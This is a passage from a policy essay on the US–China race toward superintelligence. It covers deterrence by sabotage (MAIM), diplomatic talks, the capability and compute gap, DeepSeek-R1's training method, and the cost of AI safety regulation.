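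*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that shows why retaliation mattered so much. Let q be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, R the damage from retaliation if it fails, and C the loss from attempting the strike. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (C + (1 − q)R)/q. If, for illustration, C is 10 and R is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than about 122 when q is 0.9 and more than 9,100 when q is 0.1. A country with a secure arsenal can therefore risk waiting.

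In the paper's model of an AGI race, a winner that controls its AGI dominates the loser completely, so the loser has no second strike. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that deterrence has to work before anyone builds superintelligence. It also suggests that MAIM would be less stable than MAD, because a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act.

### Sabotage that slows but does not deter

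Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the think tank RAND, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting a project "would entail essentially the same costs" as having a rival disable it, in which case a state might as well go ahead with the project.

Invented numbers can illustrate the objection. Let p be the chance that rivals disable the project, G the gain if they leave it alone, and D the extra loss from being disabled rather than stopping voluntarily. Racing is better than stopping if (1 − p)G > pD. Suppose G is 100 and p is 0.9, so the left side is 10. If D is 0, roughly the assumption in the RAND analysis, racing is better even though the project will probably fail. If D is 20, the right side is 18 and stopping is better.

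Rivals could raise D by threatening more than the project, as they would on the top rung of the ladder. But Abecassis warns that this would replace a threat to make the project fail with a threat to punish the whole country, which is more likely to lead to war. The gain may also be much larger than 100 if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, and the larger it is, the more dangerous the threats needed to deter a state. With G at 1,000 and p still at 0.9, D would have to be more than 111.

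Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that threats will not deter. That state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and early, limited attacks would warn it that worse could follow. Abecassis's experience with war games gives this some support. The US and China often sabotaged each other's projects in the games, which slowed development but did not stop it.

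Delaney's rough estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* start with a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the US would back down. Multiplying these gives a 42% chance of such a delay and about a 25% chance that the US would then back down.

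These are one researcher's guesses, but they fit the reply that sabotage may slow a state it cannot deter. A delay would not necessarily improve safety. Six months would be at least half of the American lead, as Amodei estimates it. Unless China slowed down too, the race would be closer and both sides would have less time for testing.

### Would a nuclear power risk it?

The RAND paper also calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the real coercion is a bid to dominate everyone, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Even if they are right, China might not dare to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mazarr and his colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,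 he adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, since MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more doubtful. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over seemingly harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. But they think one might if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, much as the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, the threat becomes credible only when little time remains to negotiate.

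### Protecting AI projects instead

MAIM would keep AI projects vulnerable, but some RAND researchers want to protect them. Mazarr wants the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely, and the US would also hide, disperse and harden its facilities. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, and he wants the same to be true of AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

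In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone. Partial protection could therefore be less stable than either strategy.

Whether rivals would attack depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects "a thousand incremental steps", with faster progress in some fields than in others, so that no country suddenly gains a decisive advantage. If he is right, China would have little reason to attack. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is also skeptical and cites *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example of the hype about AI's effects on deterrence. If research did suddenly accelerate in one country, its rival would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack.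 Amodei's account of much faster progress in 2026 is some evidence against Mazarr's view, but it does not show one country leaving the other behind.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the two leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They may only have renamed AI, so the phrase is not evidence that they share the fears behind MAIM.

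Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

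*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends crisis hotlines, regular talks and human control of the most serious military decisions. But these measures would also appeal to governments that had never considered sabotage, so any connection between the talks and MAIM is an inference. An agreed limit on automated AI research, or inspections of data centres, would be much better evidence of a connection.

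Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Export controls slow a rival without damaging anything. Abecassis asks why states are not already sabotaging each other's AI, and he mentions these controls as an exception. Nobody can tell from public evidence whether states are already doing this, because a saboteur would try to make the damage look like an ordinary fault.

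## Is China as close as the strategists fear?

Aschenbrenner thinks China can compete for superintelligence, and MAIM depends on China being able to at least detect and wreck an American attempt. Toner, Xiao and Ding had already argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that China was years behind, and that fear of it was therefore a poor reason to leave AI companies unregulated.

Schmidt and Wang, two of the people they were answering, later co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy". Schmidt had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", and in May 2023 Wang called America's position "relatively precarious".

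### The skeptics' case in 2023

Chinese researchers told Toner and colleagues that their country's large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Some famous Chinese models were also weaker than they looked. WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models to reach that total. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, with recorded demonstrations, and users found that it struggled with basic maths.

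Toner and colleagues thought Chinese developers relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research. If so, China would probably slow down when the US did, and American safety rules would shrink the US lead less than they seemed to.

Chinese developers also had handicaps at home. Ding and Xiao found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Censorship made chatbots harder to build. One chief executive joked that Chinese models could not count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A draft rule would have made developers verify that their training data was true, which is close to impossible for text gathered from across the web. American companies could therefore accept substantial regulation and still have more freedom than their Chinese competitors.

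There was good evidence about the state of Chinese models in early 2023, but weaker evidence about how fast they could improve. If they improved fast enough, China could be two years behind and still catch up in one year.

### Inventing AI and using it

Ding (2023) makes a separate argument that does not depend on whose models are better. His Senate testimony of September 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, distinguishes a country's ability to invent a technology from its ability to spread it through the economy, which he calls diffusion. He thinks diffusion is often the better guide to long-term growth. He says observers overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War because they looked at its inventions and not at how little its economy used them.

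He thought people were making the same mistake about China. His main figures were these:

| Measure | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| World rank for access to and use of information technology (2017) | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms' adoption of cloud computing (2018) | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–21) | 29 | 159 |
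| Average world rank on indicators of innovation (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on indicators of diffusion (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |

The last two rows depend on how Ding chose to divide an index of national innovation into two groups. All the figures are now old. For example, Ding said Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts China ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

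Ding also pointed out that the argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that it hardly mattered who "won" electricity, because every developed country ended up with it. If AI is like electricity, Ding is right to focus on adoption, but a country's adoption of cloud computing would matter much less if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage within months.

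### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced models of this kind only four months earlier and had not published how it trained them.

DeepSeek did publish its method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers started with V3, a language model they had already built, and gave it problems in maths, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program scored each one, mostly on whether it was correct, and the training then compared every score with the average for the group:

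advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that can already solve some of the problems.

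This training raised the model's accuracy on a difficult American school maths competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, the developers added examples of readable reasoning, ran more of the same training, and trained the model on about 800,000 further examples. A final round rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

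R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at fixing real software bugs and at maths, where it scored 79.8% on the same competition to o1's 79.2%. o1 did better on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and much better on short factual ones (47% to 30.1%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which R1 scores 139.3. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models, the smaller o1-mini from September 2024 (136.6) and the full o1 from December (142.7).

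R1's cost caused more alarm than its scores. A later version of DeepSeek's paper estimates that R1 cost $294,000 to train, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This covers only the reasoning stages and preparing the data for them. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives about $5.6 million for that model's final training run, leaving out earlier research and experiments. Neither figure includes what it costs to build a company that can train such models, such as paying staff, funding failed attempts and buying the chips.

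Investors nevertheless worried that good AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value.

### What R1 changed

Some people took R1 as proof that export controls had failed, but it is weak evidence of that because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell to China until the US tightened those rules in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his biggest obstacle is getting more chips, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*.

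Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", that DeepSeek's costs were roughly on trend. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. He thought export controls mattered more than ever, because building AI smarter than nearly all humans would take millions of chips. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he had an interest in this conclusion.

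R1 took about a fifth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 22 months earlier. Aschenbrenner treats algorithmic progress of half an order of magnitude a year as ordinary. At that rate, a developer should have been able to match GPT-4 with about an eighth of its compute by the time R1 came out. R1 used somewhat more than that and was a much better model. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a very good team was progressing at about the speed of the field and had not suddenly overcome the need for chips.

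The skeptics overestimated the gap when they wrote that China was "years, not months" behind. The largest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months, and the average is seven. R1 also weakens the claim that Chinese developers depended on copying published research, since OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked but had not explained how to train one. Censorship did not prevent R1's development, perhaps because the model's biggest gains came from maths and code, where there is little to censor.

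But OpenAI still went first, which fits the image of the slipstream. DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not added them deliberately. And R1 does not weaken Ding's argument about diffusion, because one strong model does not show how well Chinese factories and hospitals use AI.

### The gap in late 2026

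Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, which is similar because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

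In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web interfaces. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, of 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

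The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the difference may be due to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against helping with hacking, so their answers would contain few examples of it to train on. The result also shows that a model can match the leaders at what most customers want and still be far behind at something that matters to armies.

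Percentages are less useful. Stanford's index put the gap at 2.7% in the spring. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found 9% in May and 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. These numbers come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. When the best models already get nearly everything right, a 3% difference may also reflect a large difference in ability.

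The gap in months depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods, which can give very different results, as they do for R1. R1 came out four months after o1-mini, which it beat, but only five weeks after o1, which was still ahead of it. The third method compares trend lines. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and a line rising at that rate from o1-mini passes R1's score about two months before R1's release.

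CAISI relies partly on tests whose questions are not public, which led some developers to call its verdict on V4 Pro a "hit piece", according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). Outsiders cannot check these tests, and CAISI belongs to the government that runs the export controls. But keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training their models for the tests, which is a good reason to take the longer estimates seriously. The gap may also be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and warns of a gap of up to nine months.

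### Chips and customers

The US is much further ahead in compute. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. The writer Scott Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years (*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Astral Codex Ten). The measured gap between the two countries' models is shorter, probably because following takes fewer resources than leading and methods spread quickly.

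In an intelligence explosion, the difference in compute might matter more than the difference in model quality. If two countries had equally good automated AI researchers, the one with seven times the compute could run about seven times as many copies of them. A country can therefore match its rival on benchmarks and still be at a serious disadvantage in the race Aschenbrenner describes.

This advantage depends on policy. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling China the chip with the best performance for its price at the time would have cut the ratio to about two. The projections predate Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200, an older chip, so the real ratio in 2026 may have been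 below ten. The US tightened its rules again in November, but chips already in China will keep working.

Adoption is a third way to judge how close China is. By June 2026 a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen". The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

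Ding's argument supports the opposite view. In his testimony, he cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. An American company that uses a cheap Chinese model well is diffusing AI through the American economy, whoever invented it. The security worry may be justified for a power grid, but it is harder to see why it should apply to restaurant recommendations.

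### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Chinese policy focuses mostly on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Alexander describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China aims to stay within a year or two of American models, spend about ten years catching up in chips, and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. He infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since otherwise they would not accept being a year or two behind.

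Schmidt has come close to Ding's argument. In August 2025, five months after "Superintelligence Strategy", he and Selina Xu warned in the New York Times that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could leave the US behind China, which they thought cared more about using existing AI than about surpassing humans. This view also weakens the case for MAIM, because a government that doubts superintelligence is possible has little reason to sabotage someone else's attempt at it.

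Some evidence counts against this picture. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence. In testimony on Chinese technology appropriation, William Hannas of CSET told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China's progress towards AGI was one of two subjects that had "fascinated—and terrified" him for decades. But companies have less influence over the government in China than in the US, and DeepSeek is much poorer than its American competitors, so the state would probably have to lead any huge data-centre programme.

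Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, makes the better objection that Chinese leaders could change their minds. The Communist Party has often moved enormous sums quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity. An American breakthrough or American talk of decisive advantage might change the Party's mind, and Trump and Xi have now discussed the subject in person. China's present aims are a reason not to panic, but they are a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

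### What safety rules would cost

The skeptics' old argument for regulation no longer works when the American lead is only months, because rules that slowed developers enough could use it up. Alexander makes a different argument, based on how much the rules would burden developers. In November 2025 he looked at the main American proposals, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results to the government.

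He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do this kind of testing, had annual budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that 1% was more realistic once he counted staff time and delay. He added another 1% for the rules that campaigners might ask for next. With that 2% taken off, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would be about 9.8 times the size.

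If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Alexander estimates, the drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten the US lead by three to six days. Selling China advanced chips could shorten it far more, yet he notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support the sales. He also thinks some safety rules would help the US stay ahead. SB 53, for example, makes companies report how they protect their model weights from theft.

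Krishnan objects that the direct cost is the wrong thing to measure. He says about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department but slow the company down by much more than 2.5%. Staff wait for approval, managers avoid anything that might need it, and rules tend to accumulate. If AI is speeding up its own development, a country in a close race cannot risk slowing down.

He is right that friction can be a bigger burden than salaries, but the estimate has room for error. If the true burden were ten times as large, or 20%, the same method would give a delay of one to two months. That would be serious if the lead is four months but bearable if it is nine. Many of SB 53's rules also require companies to publish or report something, which need not slow their research.

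The estimate does not cover rules meant to slow development, such as Amodei's proposed speed limits, which would deliberately give up part of the lead.
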